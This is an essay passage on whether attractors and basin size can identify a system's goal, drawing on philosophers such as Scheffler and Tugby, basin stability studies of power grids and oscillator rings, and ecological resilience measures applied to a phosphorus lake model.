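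The count also depends on how we describe the system, so it is informative only after someone has decided which variables matter. One commenter points out that we could add dummy variables that the system resets to zero at every step. Ten dummies with two possible values each would add 10 bits to any system's score without changing anything of interest. The velocities of the billiard balls act much like these dummies, because friction resets them all to zero. In the rough count above, the billiard table scores 319 bits, all from the velocities. The valley with ten dips scores only about 37, but nearly 17 of those come from the ball's position.

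Another answer to the triviality objection is to check whether a short description covers all the members of the target. The condition x² = 2 covers both roots and nothing else. If a target set were made by collecting whatever states a system happened to end up in, those states would usually have to be listed one by one. This test matches how people use "or" in describing goals. Someone who wants tea or coffee wants a hot drink, whereas "tea or a win for the visiting team" sounds like two goals. But "short" is relative to a vocabulary. A commenter on Flint's essay says that whether a target set seems like a natural class depends on what the observer has seen before. Flint agrees and adds that people then build more systems around the classes they already find natural.

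### The cat at the mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler found a problem of several goals that arises even when no end state occurs, which he called the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains how it arises. Braithwaite and others identified a system's goal by what the system succeeds in doing, so a falcon's goal is to catch prey because falcons keep catching it. But a great deal of goal-directed behavior fails, and if a system doesn't have to reach its goal, it is unclear what determines the goal. In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out, and its crouching is consistent with being after either a mouse or a bird.

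Woodfield, who didn't hold Braithwaite's theory, worked out how someone who did might answer. They might say that the cat's goal is whatever its behavior would have led to without obstacles. The absence of something essential, such as a mouse, counts as an obstacle. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased and caught it, so the goal was a mouse.

Scheffler had already described a case that this answer doesn't handle. If a bowl of cream had appeared within reach, the cat would have gone to it, so by the same reasoning its goal was cream. The counterfactual test therefore produces too many goals. It can also miss a goal. In Tugby's example, the cat's owner offers it salmon just as the mouse comes out, and the cat forgets about the mouse. It is then false that the cat would have caught the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. Tugby's *Teleology* gives a similar example based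 on Scheffler's dog, which is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. If it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold when the door opens and decide to stay in, but that wouldn't show that it had been pawing in order to stay.

Woodfield could reply that the salmon and the cold are obstacles, but that reply needs a definition of "obstacle". Tugby argues that nobody could list everything that might prevent a cat from catching a mouse. If we instead define an obstacle as anything that would prevent the outcome, the analysis amounts to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any outcome. Philosophers who tried to define dispositions such as fragility using counterfactuals ran into the same trouble. Tugby thinks the prospects for goals are no better, but doesn't claim to have proved it. Tugby proposes instead that goal-directedness is a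 real property of a system that makes the counterfactuals true and can't be reduced to them.

Systems with attractors escape part of this difficulty. In the two-dip system, a push is an obstacle to reaching +1 if it carries the ball to 0 or beyond. The basin boundary settles this, so we don't need a separate list of obstacles. Tugby asks whether an animal's goals determine what it would do or the other way around. For the ball, the rule of motion makes counterfactuals about what it would do true, and we can work them out without mentioning goals.

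The cream is harder to deal with. "If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone to it" has the same form as "if the ball had been at −0.3, it would have gone to −1." Scheffler assumes that the cat has one true goal, the mouse, and that the cream is a distraction from it. This is plausible for a cat, which presumably has something in its head that is about mice, but the ball has nothing comparable. For the ball, it seems more accurate to accept both counterfactuals and ask whether they describe two goals that depend on the circumstances or one broader goal, as food would be for the cat.

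### Blocking one of the ends

One way to find out is to block an end state and see whether the system turns to another. If a cat can't get at the mouse and goes to the cream instead, that is some evidence it was after food. If it keeps waiting at the blocked hole with the cream beside it, it was probably after the mouse. This substitution test is a suggestion, not an established method, and it needs care.

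A test for an either-or goal has to block the end, not just the means. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts Sommerhoff's observation about a rat that has learned its way through a maze to a box of food. If the experimenter floods the maze, the rat swims to the box. This shows that the rat persists by changing its means, but it would do the same whether it wanted that particular box or any food at all. To tell which, the experimenter would have to close the box and put food somewhere else.

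Pushing the system into the other basin doesn't work as a test either, because all three readings predict the same result. A test has to leave the system where it is and make its usual end state unavailable. For the two-dip system, we can put a wall at 0.5 and release the ball at 0.3. The ball rolls right until it touches the wall and stays there, although nothing blocks the dip at −1. Its direction depends only on its position, and the rule moves it right at every point between 0 and the wall. The same thing happens in the square-root program if we add a line that resets any guess above 1.2 to 1.2. Starting from 1, the guess climbs to 1.2 and stays there. The slope at 1.2 is still steep, so the program never halts, and the guess never becomes negative. Neither system switches to its other end state when the usual one is blocked, which counts in favor of the conditional reading.

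The result changes if the program draws a new random guess between −10 and 10 whenever it has run for 5,000 steps without halting. Without the block, it still goes from 1 to +1.414. With the block, it gets stuck at 1.2 and draws new guesses until it gets a negative number, which takes two draws on average, and then it ends at −1.414. The program now turns to the other root when it can't reach the first, so "a number whose square is 2" is a reasonable description of its goal. The addition is only a step counter and a source of random numbers, so passing the test is no sign of intelligence or planning.

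The results are more informative if we block each end in turn.

| A blocked on the way to A | B blocked on the way to B | Reading supported |
|---|---|---|
| Stays stuck | Stays stuck | Conditional goals |
| Turns to B | Turns to A | Disjunctive goal |
| Stays stuck | Turns to A | Single goal, A |

Removing the block afterward also helps. If a system turned to B but goes back as soon as A is available again, A was apparently its first choice and B a substitute, which is closer to a single goal than to an either-or one. The test also needs a comparison without the block. Tugby's cat leaves even an open mousehole for the salmon, so if it leaves a blocked one, the block doesn't explain why.

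Some ways of blocking an end give misleading results. We could remove the right-hand dip by tilting the whole landscape, for instance by changing the rule to x' = x − x³ − 0.5. The only attractor is then at about −1.19, and a ball resting at +1 rolls there. The tilt changed the rule everywhere and pushed the ball across, so the move only looks like substitution. A fair block changes the rule only close to the end state.

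Random disturbances also make the result less clear-cut. If they keep jostling the ball in the two-dip system, it will eventually cross the hump with or without the wall. The wall makes it cross sooner, because a ball held at 0.5 has to climb only 0.11 to reach the top, compared with 0.25 from the bottom of the right-hand dip. Once in the left-hand dip, the ball will tend to stay longer, since it has to climb the full 0.25 to get back. A jostled ball therefore substitutes −1 for +1 to some extent, depending on how hard it is jostled and how long we wait.

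The billiard table passes the test too easily. If we put a brick where a ball was about to stop, the ball hits the brick and stops somewhere else. But every place on the table is a resting place, so the ball could hardly fail, and being stuck is the same as being finished. The test is informative only when the system can get stuck outside the target, as the two-dip ball could at the wall and the square-root program could at 1.2.

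The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Flint's definition applies to everything involved in producing the outcome, which in practice may include the person who runs the program. If that person wants the positive root, sees −1.414 and restarts the program from a positive guess, the person and program together have the single goal +1.414. If the person only needs a number whose square is 2 and tries a negative guess when the program gets stuck at 1.2, the two together have a disjunctive goal. In both cases, the unmodified loop alone has conditional goals.

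## Basin volume: does the largest basin mark the goal?

Most systems with two attractors lack the mirror symmetry that made basin size useless for choosing between the square-root program's two roots. Adding a constant push of 0.2 to the two-dip equation gives

x' = x − x³ + 0.2

which has attractors at about 1.088 and −0.879, with the basin boundary at about −0.209 instead of 0. More starting states now seem to lead to the upper attractor than to the lower one. For anyone who thinks that such a system has a single goal, basin size offers a way to find it without asking what the system is for. But both basins are infinitely long, so "larger" needs a definition.

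### Basin stability

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed one. The basin stability of an attractor A is the probability that a state drawn from a reference distribution lies in A's basin. As an integral, it is

S(A) = ∫ 1_B(x) ρ(x) dx

where ρ is the density of the reference distribution and 1_B(x) equals 1 if x is in the basin and 0 if it isn't. If the distribution is uniform over some region, S(A) is the share of the region's volume that belongs to the basin.

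A basin in a system with hundreds of variables is usually too intricate to map, but its basin stability is easy to estimate:

1. Draw N starting states at random from the reference distribution.
2. Simulate the system from each one until it is clear where it settles.
3. Count the runs that reach A and divide by N.

Each run is like the toss of a biased coin, so the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true basin stability and N is the number of runs. For p = 0.9 and N = 500, that is about 0.013. With 500 runs it never exceeds 0.023, however many variables the system has. Small basins need many more runs to measure accurately. If a basin covers a millionth of the region, it takes about 100 million runs to estimate its size to within 10 percent, and 500 runs would almost certainly miss it.

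Following the basins as an external condition changes also takes more computation, since researchers normally start again at each new setting. Haerter, Wagemakers and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Basin Tracking*, reuse the earlier results. Their method makes a few new runs at each setting and adds the results to the old counts, which it gives less weight. If the new results fit the old counts worse than they fit an estimate that ignores those counts, the method discards the old counts and samples densely again. On a network of oscillators with 300 variables, this made the computation almost six times faster.

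For Step 2, we need to know which attractor a run has reached, which is hard to tell in a climate model that takes too much computing time to run again. In *Alternate states and intermingledness in complex high-dimensional systems*, Datseris, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) sort existing simulations into groups by summary figures such as the average temperature near the end of a run. They then divide the average distance between runs in the same group by the average distance between runs in different groups. A result near 1 means the chosen figure can't separate the groups. The same two states of an ocean current can look far apart on one variable and identical on another.

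### Where the starting states come from

For x' = x − x³ + 0.2, every start above −0.209 leads to the upper attractor, so no simulation is needed to find its basin. The attractor's basin stability depends heavily on the reference distribution of starting points.

| Starts drawn evenly from | Basin stability of the upper attractor |
|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.55 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.60 |
| −2 to 0 | 0.10 |
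| −100 to 100 | 0.501 |

Every row uses the same equation. The lower attractor has by far the larger basin on the range from −2 to 0, but the two basins are practically equal on very wide ranges.

Even with the range fixed, basin stability depends on which variable we draw evenly. Suppose x is the logarithm of a population's size, so the range from −2 to 2 covers sizes from 0.135 to 7.39. If we draw the sizes evenly instead of their logarithms, the upper attractor's basin stability rises from 0.55 to 0.91, even though the population still follows the same rule. If we draw evenly from the reciprocal of the size, which is the space available per individual, it falls to 0.15.

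Basin volume can measure how likely a system is to arrive at an attractor, or how likely it is to return there after a disturbance. Menck and colleagues treat the two as almost equivalent, and they are if both use the same distribution of starting states. But a disturbance often moves the system from wherever it already is. If a shock moves the ball by an amount drawn evenly from −1 to 1, a ball at the upper attractor always returns, and a ball at the lower one returns 83 percent of the time. These return probabilities add up to more than 100 percent, whereas the probabilities of arriving at each attractor cannot.

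A system can be very unlikely to reach a state from a random start and still stay there when slightly disturbed. Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti (2026), in *Rare but stable*, simulated particles that move around a ring while each keeps its own rhythm. They found families of stable patterns that a million random starts never reached. But when they started the particles in one of these patterns, it survived small kicks. A pattern with ten bands could withstand typical kicks of about 2.6 degrees per particle. The patterns are stable only in the weaker sense of the ball on the sticky table, so they aren't strictly attractors.

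### What linear stability missed in power grids

Engineers have traditionally judged stability by linear analysis, the test based on the slope of the rule at the attractor. It covers only very small disturbances.

In a power grid, all the generators have to turn in step, at 50 or 60 cycles a second. If a short circuit cuts the only line from a generator, the turbine still receives power that the generator can't send out, so the turbine speeds up. When the line reconnects, the generator may fall back into step or settle into a different, damaging motion. Linear analysis predicts recovery whenever the line can carry more power than the generator supplies, but if the line was out for too long, the generator has already left the basin of the in-step state.

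Menck and colleagues used basin stability to study a related puzzle about networks. They simulated 100 oscillators in a ring, each connected to its nearest neighbors, and replaced more and more of the connections with random ones. As the networks became more random, they became better at staying in step by the linear measure, but their basin stability fell exponentially. The linear result suggests that power grids and brains, which both rely on synchrony, should look like random networks, but real ones are much more regular. After comparing the structure of eight real networks, four neural and four electrical, the group conjectured that they are a compromise between the two kinds of stability. That explanation is speculative, because the simulated oscillators were simple chaotic systems and not generators or neurons, and the simulations can't show why a grid was built in a certain way.

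Disturbing one node of a grid at a time produced a more practical result. In simulated grids with 100 nodes, the weakest nodes tended to be next to dead ends, which are parts of the grid connected to the rest by a single line. In a model of the Northern European grid, adding 27 lines was enough to leave no node with poor stability. Linear analysis could not have identified the weak nodes, because the synchronous state recovered from small disturbances at every node.

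Later models complicate this finding. Büttner, Kurths and Hellmann (2022), in *Ambient Forcing*, simulated grids in which electronic inverters connect the power sources and consumers draw fixed amounts of power, and found that the number of lines meeting at a node predicted its stability better than its position relative to dead ends did. Most random combinations of voltages and currents in these grids break the laws of circuits, so the researchers couldn't simply draw starting states at random. They instead pushed the grid in a random direction and kept only the part of the push that the laws allow. The resulting distribution of starting states depends on the variables they used to describe the grid, even though they knew fairly well what kinds of faults they wanted to imitate.

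### Basins with tentacles

In the two-dip system each basin surrounds its attractor, so a large basin suggests a wide margin of safety. This can be badly wrong for systems with many variables. The best-studied case is a ring of n identical oscillators, each of which interacts with its two neighbors. If θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, meaning how far it is through its cycle, the rule is

θᵢ' = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

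In one attractor all the oscillators are in phase. In the others, known as twisted states, the phase advances by the same amount from each oscillator to the next and makes q full turns around the ring. The winding number q is positive for turns in one direction and negative for turns in the other. A twisted state in a ring of n oscillators is stable if q lies between −n/4 and n/4, so a ring of 83 oscillators has 41 attractors, including the in-phase state.

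Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan, in *The size of the sync basin* (2006), started such rings from random states and found that basin size falls with the winding number q as e^(−kq²), a bell curve. Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod later measured the distance from each twisted state to the nearest way out of its basin. They treated the basin as a cube of that size and got e^(−4|q|) instead.

Zhang and Strogatz (2021) explained the disagreement in *Basins with Tentacles*. For 83 oscillators, the cubes together fill no more than 10⁻³⁴ of the state space, while the basins fill practically all of it, so almost all of each basin lies outside its cube. In a large ring, a typical state in a basin differs from its attractor by about 1.81 radians per oscillator, which is also the typical difference between two randomly chosen states. A line drawn outward from an attractor leaves the basin long before that distance,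 but often re-enters it farther out. Zhang and Strogatz compare the basin to an octopus, with a small head around the attractor and nearly all its volume in long tentacles.

Zhang and Strogatz explain this shape with a counting argument. Suppose that every basin fitted into a box half as wide as the state space in each direction. Each box would cover at most 1/2⁸³ of the space, so filling the space would take about 10²⁵ basins, but the ring has only 41. Basins must therefore stretch across the space unless the number of attractors grows exponentially with the number of variables. The argument also allows basins shaped like wide slabs, but Zhang and Strogatz expect tentacles to be common.

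The bell curve comes from adding many random numbers. The winding number of a random state is the sum of the phase differences around the ring, each of which is equally likely to be anything from minus half a turn to half a turn. Groisman, De Vita and colleagues (2025), in *The size of the sync basin resolved*, argued that the winding number settles before distant oscillators can affect each other, so the bell curve lasts. Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, then proved the octopus picture for a ring with a slightly different interaction, one that keeps getting stronger until two neighbors are half a turn apart. In that ring the winding number practically never changes, and for large n the basin of the state with winding number q fills a fraction

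√(6/(πn)) e^(−6q²/n)

of the state space. With 100 oscillators, this is about 14 percent for the in-phase state and one in 3,000 for q = 10.

Groisman also calculated the size of the octopus's head, the part of the basin around the attractor. Distances are measured as the square root of the sum of the squared phase changes, in radians. For 100 oscillators, a push of 2.2 in the worst direction takes the ring out of the in-phase basin, while a push in a random direction has to be about 7. Most of the basin's states are about 18 from the attractor. So we can learn very little from the basin's volume about which shocks near the attractor the ring will recover from.

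### When closeness guarantees nothing

In the ring, states close enough to an attractor do at least lead to it. A riddled basin doesn't offer even that guarantee.

Schultz and colleagues tested whether basin stability still works for riddled basins and basins with fractal boundaries. Their fractal example was a driven pendulum with four main attractors. They simulated the same 1,000 starting points repeatedly, keeping fewer digits of each number each time. Some points reached different attractors depending on the number of digits, but the share reaching each attractor mostly stayed within one standard error. The errors seem to have roughly canceled out, so basin stability can be reliable even when predictions for individual points are not.

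The estimates were much less reliable for a system with three riddled basins, each of which has pieces of the other two scattered throughout it. Keeping fewer digits changed the estimated shares by up to 50 percent, with no clear pattern. The estimates were steadier close to one of the attractors, because its basin fills more of the surrounding space as the distance shrinks. A small disturbance there is likely to be harmless, but no disturbance is small enough to be guaranteed harmless. Such an attractor doesn't draw in all nearby states, and counts as an attractor only under a definition that requires a basin with positive volume. If it is a goal, the system is likely, but not certain, to keep pursuing it after a small disturbance.

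*Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) applies Sprott and Xiong's classification of basins, which uses the probability that a point within a given distance of an attractor lies in its basin. For the upper attractor of x' = x − x³ + 0.2, this probability is 1 up to a distance of 1.297 and then falls toward one half as the distance grows. For a riddled basin, the probability is below 1 at every distance.

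### Arriving in time and in one piece

Basin stability counts a run as a success if the system reaches the attractor, however long it takes and whatever happens on the way. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) proposes counting only some of these runs, such as those that stay within a certain region or return quickly enough.

Finite-time basin stability is the probability of returning to within a stated distance of the attractor by a stated time T. In the original two-dip system, with starts drawn evenly from −1 to 1, the attractor at +1 has a basin stability of 0.5. The probability of getting within 0.01 of it is 0.34 by T = 3 and 0.48 by T = 5, because balls released near the hump take a long time to leave it.

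*Bounding the first exit from the basin* (Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2017) uses basin stability to study repeated shocks. If each shock comes after the system has recovered from the last, a basin stability of 0.9 gives a 35 percent chance of staying in the basin through ten shocks. If the shocks come faster, their effects can add up. A rapid series of shocks soon drove a simulated pendulum out of its basin, although it would have recovered from every possible single shock.

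*Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) defines survivability as the share of starting states from which a system stays in a desirable region up to a given time. This definition does not refer to an attractor. In a simple model of the carbon cycle, some runs pass through a state with almost no carbon on land before returning to an attractor with plenty. Basin stability counts these runs as recoveries, although, as Hellmann and colleagues point out, human civilization would have collapsed in the meantime.

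Their simulated neurons are an even clearer case. Every network they tried eventually synchronized completely, which in this model represents an epileptic seizure, so the synchronized state has a basin stability of 1. If the largest basin marked the goal, the network's goal would be a seizure, even though its healthy behavior is the long period of irregular activity before that.

### The largest-basin argument

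The argument for choosing a goal by basin size is that a system favors the attractor it reaches from the most starting states, and that a system's goal is the end it favors.

The idea that the largest basin marks a system's goal has some appeal. Plasticity is one of the marks of goal-directed behavior, and a system shows the most plasticity toward the attractor with the largest basin. If we know only that the system started in a random state, that attractor is also our best single guess about where it will end up. Some researchers reason similarly about neural networks, using volumes in the space of possible weight settings.

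Which basin is largest depends on the reference distribution and the coordinates. In x' = x − x³ + 0.2, the upper attractor has the larger basin on the range from −2 to 2, but the lower one has the larger basin on the range from −2 to 0. The system is the same in both cases, so a goal chosen by basin volume seems to reflect the choice of range more than the system.

A defender can reply that the system's actual environment supplies the distribution of starting states, so we don't need to choose one. Engineers already work this way. Brzeski, Lazarek and colleagues recommend drawing starts only from the states that a machine can reach in practice (*Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch*, 2016). Using the actual distribution also deals with the problem of coordinates. If populations start at certain sizes with certain frequencies,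 taking logarithms doesn't change how many end at the upper attractor.

The reply is a good one, but it means that two identical systems in different surroundings could have different goals. Also, once a system has settled at an attractor, its environment usually disturbs it from there. If shocks are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, a ball at the upper attractor always returns to it, and a ball at the lower one returns 83 percent of the time. Each attractor is therefore the most likely end state for a ball already there. The actual environment then supports the conditional reading, on which the system has a different goal in each basin.

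Even with an agreed distribution of starting states, the largest basin may be small. In Groisman's ring with 10,000 oscillators, the in-phase state has the largest basin, but 98.6 percent of random starts lead somewhere else. Its basin is less than 0.1 percent larger than that of a state with one full twist. If we called the in-phase state the goal, the ring would nearly always fail to reach it, and our choice of goal would depend on a tiny difference in volume. If we counted single twists to the left and right as the same outcome, that outcome would have a larger basin than the in-phase state.

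If a goal can be a set of end states, as Flint allows, the rule "choose the largest basin" always selects the set of all the system's attractors, because that set has a larger basin than any single attractor. The goal is then to reach any one of them. The rule selects a single attractor only if we assume beforehand that a goal must be a single attractor, which is what the argument was supposed to support.

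The word "favors" is also misleading, because basin size summarizes many possible runs and doesn't describe a tendency within any one of them. A ball released at −0.5 under x' = x − x³ + 0.2 rolls to −0.879 and returns there after small pushes. More starting points lead to the upper attractor, but that has no effect on this ball's motion. If the upper attractor were the ball's goal, the ball would be moving away from its goal each time it returned from a small upward push.

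A single run can favor one attractor if random disturbances never stop, because the ball crosses the boundary from time to time and may spend most of its time near one attractor. When the disturbances are weak, which attractor this is depends mainly on how far the ball has to climb to leave each basin. Here the climb is 0.48 from the upper attractor and 0.08 from the lower one, so the ball spends most of its time near the upper one. But a narrow, deep basin can hold a ball longer than a wide, shallow one, so if the goal is the attractor where the ball spends the most time, it will sometimes be in the smaller basin.

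Finally, people often build things whose target has a small basin. A domino 48 millimeters tall and 8 thick falls over if someone tilts it more than about 9.5 degrees. Only about a tenth of the angles between lying on one face and lying on the other lead back to standing, yet the builder of a domino run wants the dominoes to stand until the first one is pushed. Unwanted attractors can also have large basins. In *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping cascades*, Wunderling, Gelbrecht and colleagues (2020) modeled five parts of the climate, including the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest. They used linked copies of the two-dip equation, with a push that grows with global warming. Above 4 °C of warming, the largest basins belonged to states in which four or all five parts had tipped, which the researchers call "highly undesired".

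A defender could say that these are the goals and dislikes of people, and that the domino's own goal is to lie flat. This is consistent, but a defender who says it can no longer claim that basin size helps us discover what a designed system is for. Designers usually choose the goal first and then enlarge its basin, as in Brzeski and colleagues' example of a pendulum attached to a machine to absorb its vibrations. The pendulum can settle into several motions, but only one absorbs vibration well, and others can make it worse. The engineers choose the motion they want while its basin is still small, then adjust the machine until that basin is dominant.

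## Resilience: speed of return against size of shock absorbed

In the tilted system x' = x − x³ + 0.2, the upper attractor has a larger basin volume than the lower one, and it also recovers faster and withstands larger shocks. A small displacement from it shrinks at a rate of 2.55 per unit of time, compared with 1.32 at the lower attractor, and it lies 1.30 from the basin boundary, compared with 0.67. Speed of recovery and size of shock absorbed don't always agree. Some systems recover fastest at the attractor that a moderate shock can most easily dislodge them from. Ecologists have studied this conflict as resilience since the 1970s, and one of their standard examples is a lake that can be either clear or murky.

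### Two meanings of resilience

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, separated two properties that ecologists had been calling by one name. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. He defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb changes and still keep the same relationships among its populations.

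Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks fir trees in eastern Canada. When Holling wrote, it had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare in between. When mature fir is plentiful and several dry years come in a row, the budworm multiplies too fast for its predators and parasites to control. It then kills so many trees that its own population collapses. The outbreaks thin out the fir, which would otherwise crowd out the spruce and birch. By Holling's definitions, this forest has very low stability, and its instability gives it enormous resilience.

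Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, later called both properties resilience. Engineering resilience concerns behavior near an equilibrium, especially how fast the system returns to it. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it moves to another basin, where different processes control it. Holling thought the engineering version suited people who design a machine with a single operating objective, and who assume that it has only one equilibrium or that they can keep it away from any others. If there is more than one objective, he asked, "where does the engineer search for optimal designs?"

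### From words to measurements

*Resilience of Dynamical Systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) collects 22 measures of resilience from the literature and gives them exact definitions. The basic engineering measure is the rate of return. For a system with one variable, this rate is the slope of the rule of motion at the attractor with the sign reversed, and the characteristic return time is one divided by the rate. With several variables, the direction in which the system recovers most slowly sets the rate. After a small push, some of these systems move farther from the attractor before they return, which the rate doesn't measure.

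The basic ecological measure of resilience is the distance to threshold, the shortest distance from the attractor to its basin boundary. The system will recover from any single shock smaller than this distance, whatever the shock's direction. Basin stability gives only a probability of recovery.

*Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) divides ecological resilience into four parts. Latitude is how much a system can change before it loses the ability to recover. Resistance is how hard the system is to change. Precariousness is how close the system currently is to a threshold. The fourth part is the influence of larger and smaller scales, such as market shifts or changes in climate. The paper uses body temperature to show how precariousness and resistance differ. A healthy human body is precarious because its normal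 temperature is close to the lethal limit, but it has high resistance because strong regulation makes the limit hard to reach.

Latitude can mislead if we read it as the width of a basin. In an example from Krakovská and colleagues, the attractor is at 0 and the basin's boundaries can lie at −0.1 and 10. The basin is then 10.1 wide, but a push of just over 0.1 in the negative direction takes the system out of it.

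### A lake with two resting states

Phosphorus washes into lakes from farmland and sewage and feeds algae, which cloud the water. A minimal model of this is

x' = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

where x is the amount of phosphorus in the water. The first term, a, is the inflow from outside. The second is the rate at which the water loses phosphorus. The third, as *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (2023) explains, is recycling from the lake bed. It is tiny when there is little phosphorus in the water, rises steeply, and levels off at 1. A fuller model tracks the phosphorus in the mud separately, but *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) calls a one-variable equation the basic one in the traditional analysis of lakes.

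Suppose no phosphorus flows in (a = 0) and b = 0.4. Recycling then equals loss at every fixed point, which happens at x = 0 and where x/(1 + x²) = 0.4, at x = 0.5 and x = 2. The slope of the rule is −0.4 + 2x/(1 + x²)², which is −0.40 at 0, +0.24 at 0.5 and −0.24 at 2. The lake therefore has a clear attractor at 0 and a murky one at 2, with the threshold between them at 0.5.

| Measure | Clear state | Murky state |
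|---|---|---|
| Rate of return | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Characteristic return time | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Distance to threshold | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Climb to the threshold | 0.014 | 0.106 |
| Steady push needed to reach it | 0.042 | 0.110 |

The clear lake recovers faster from small disturbances, but it turns murky if a single spill adds more than 0.5 units of phosphorus. The murky lake can lose up to 1.5 units at once, three-quarters of its phosphorus, and still become murky again. The rate of return depends only on the slope of the rule at the attractor. At 0 there is no recycling to slow the loss of phosphorus, whereas at 2 recycling offsets part of any change in the loss. The distance to the threshold depends on where recycling overtakes loss, which can't be calculated from the slope at 0.

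The last two rows measure other kinds of ecological resilience, and the murky state is more resilient by both. The climb is the height difference between the attractor and the threshold on the system's landscape. Holling proposed a similar measure in 1973, the height of the lowest point on the basin's rim. The steady push is what Krakovská and colleagues call the intensity of attraction. A constant inflow of more than 0.042 eventually tips the clear lake into the murky state, but returning it to the clear state takes a constant removal of more than 0.110.

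None of these measures covers repeated shocks, where speed and distance both matter. If a storm washes 0.3 units of phosphorus into the clear lake every 9 units of time, the lake stays on the clear side of the threshold indefinitely. If the same storm comes every 8 units, the lake recovers too little between storms, and the tenth takes it past 0.5. Krakovská and colleagues describe two model fish populations that rest at 100 kilotonnes and have the same return rate and the same threshold, 20 kilotonnes. Only the first can withstand the removal of 24 kilotonnes every six months, because the second recovers more slowly farther from the attractor.

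The measures also conflict in systems other than lakes. Krakovská and colleagues also compared five imaginary species, each of which dies out if its population falls below a threshold. The species with the highest rate of return, about 4.3, survives a sudden loss of at most 30 percent of its population, while the species with the lowest rate, 2.0, survives a loss of up to 80 percent. Four of the five species rank as the most resilient by at least one of the measures in the comparison.

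### How phosphorus changes the comparison

If some phosphorus flows in all the time, the attractors and the threshold move.

| Inflow a | Clear, threshold, murky | Rate of return (clear, murky) | Distance to threshold (clear, murky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.50, 2.00 | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.50, 1.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.06, 0.41, 2.08 | 0.28, 0.25 | 0.35, 1.67 |
| 0.03 | 0.10, 0.36, 2.12 | 0.20, 0.26 | 0.26, 1.76 |

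At an inflow of 0.03, the murky state returns faster after a disturbance and absorbs larger shocks than the clear state. Walker and colleagues describe the same change in real lakes. Many begin with a wide, deep clear-water basin of attraction and a small murky one. As farming adds phosphorus to the surrounding soil, the clear-water basin shrinks and the murky one grows.

As the clear state gets closer to its threshold, it returns more slowly after a disturbance. Slowing recovery can therefore be a sign that an attractor is about to disappear, but we can't tell which of two attractors withstands the larger shock by comparing their rates of return.

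The row for a = 0.02 also shows that ranking the two states by distance depends on the scale used. The murky lake tolerates the larger shock in absolute amounts, but the clear lake tolerates the larger one in proportional terms, because its phosphorus has to rise sevenfold to reach the threshold, while the murky lake's has to fall only fivefold. Measuring phosphorus on a logarithmic scale would therefore reverse the ranking. The rate of return avoids this problem because it is the same on both scales.

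### Do real lakes and savannas have two attractors?

All this assumes that real ecosystems have more than one attractor. Holling's 1973 paper relied mostly on historical cases for evidence. In 1939, managers at Windermere, a lake in northwest England, began an experimental fishery that removed perch and pike to help salmon and trout. Perch numbers fell drastically within three years. Nobody removed perch from the lake's North Basin after 1947, but decades later their numbers showed no sign of recovering. In Lake Erie, herring collapsed in the early 1920s under heavy fishing and didn't recover when the fishing eased, even though the water didn't reach its worst condition until later.

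A 17-year experiment on dry grazing land in the western United States varied the number of cattle. Once trees and shrubs had taken most of the soil moisture, removing the cattle didn't bring the grass back.

These cases fit the idea of two basins, but other lasting changes could also have prevented recovery. Holling admitted that the selection was biased and that the nutrient pollution cases had no controls. Experiments are better evidence. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. The treated lake's food web shifted, and signs such as slower recovery from small fluctuations appeared more than a year before the shift was complete. This supports the theory that recovery slows before a shift, but it doesn't establish that both food webs would persist under the same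 conditions, because the researchers were adding fish throughout. Schröder, Persson and De Roos reviewed 35 experiments on alternative stable states, of which only 21 were suitable tests. Of these, 13 found alternative states and 8 didn't.

Much of the evidence for forests and savannas comes from satellites. In *Global Resilience of Tropical Forest and Savanna to Critical Transitions*, Hirota, Holmgren and colleagues (2011) studied tree cover across Africa, Australia and South America. They found many places with almost no trees, many with about 20 percent cover and many with about 80 percent, but few with around 60 percent. They inferred three attractors (treeless land, savanna and forest) and estimated how the resilience of each changes with rainfall. Fire is a plausible mechanism, since grass burns easily and the fires kill young trees, whereas a closed forest shades out the grass.

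But a gap in the data doesn't prove that there are two basins. A sample can have two peaks even if every place in it has a single attractor. For example, if tree cover rises with rainfall along an S-shaped (logistic) curve from 2 to 98 percent, and rainfall is spread evenly over the sampled places, only about 28 percent of them will have between 25 and 75 percent cover, and the rest will cluster at the two ends. The measuring method can also create gaps. Hanan, Tredennick and colleagues (2014) pointed out that the satellite product estimates tree cover with an algorithm that sorts places into groups, which can produce breaks that don't exist on the ground.

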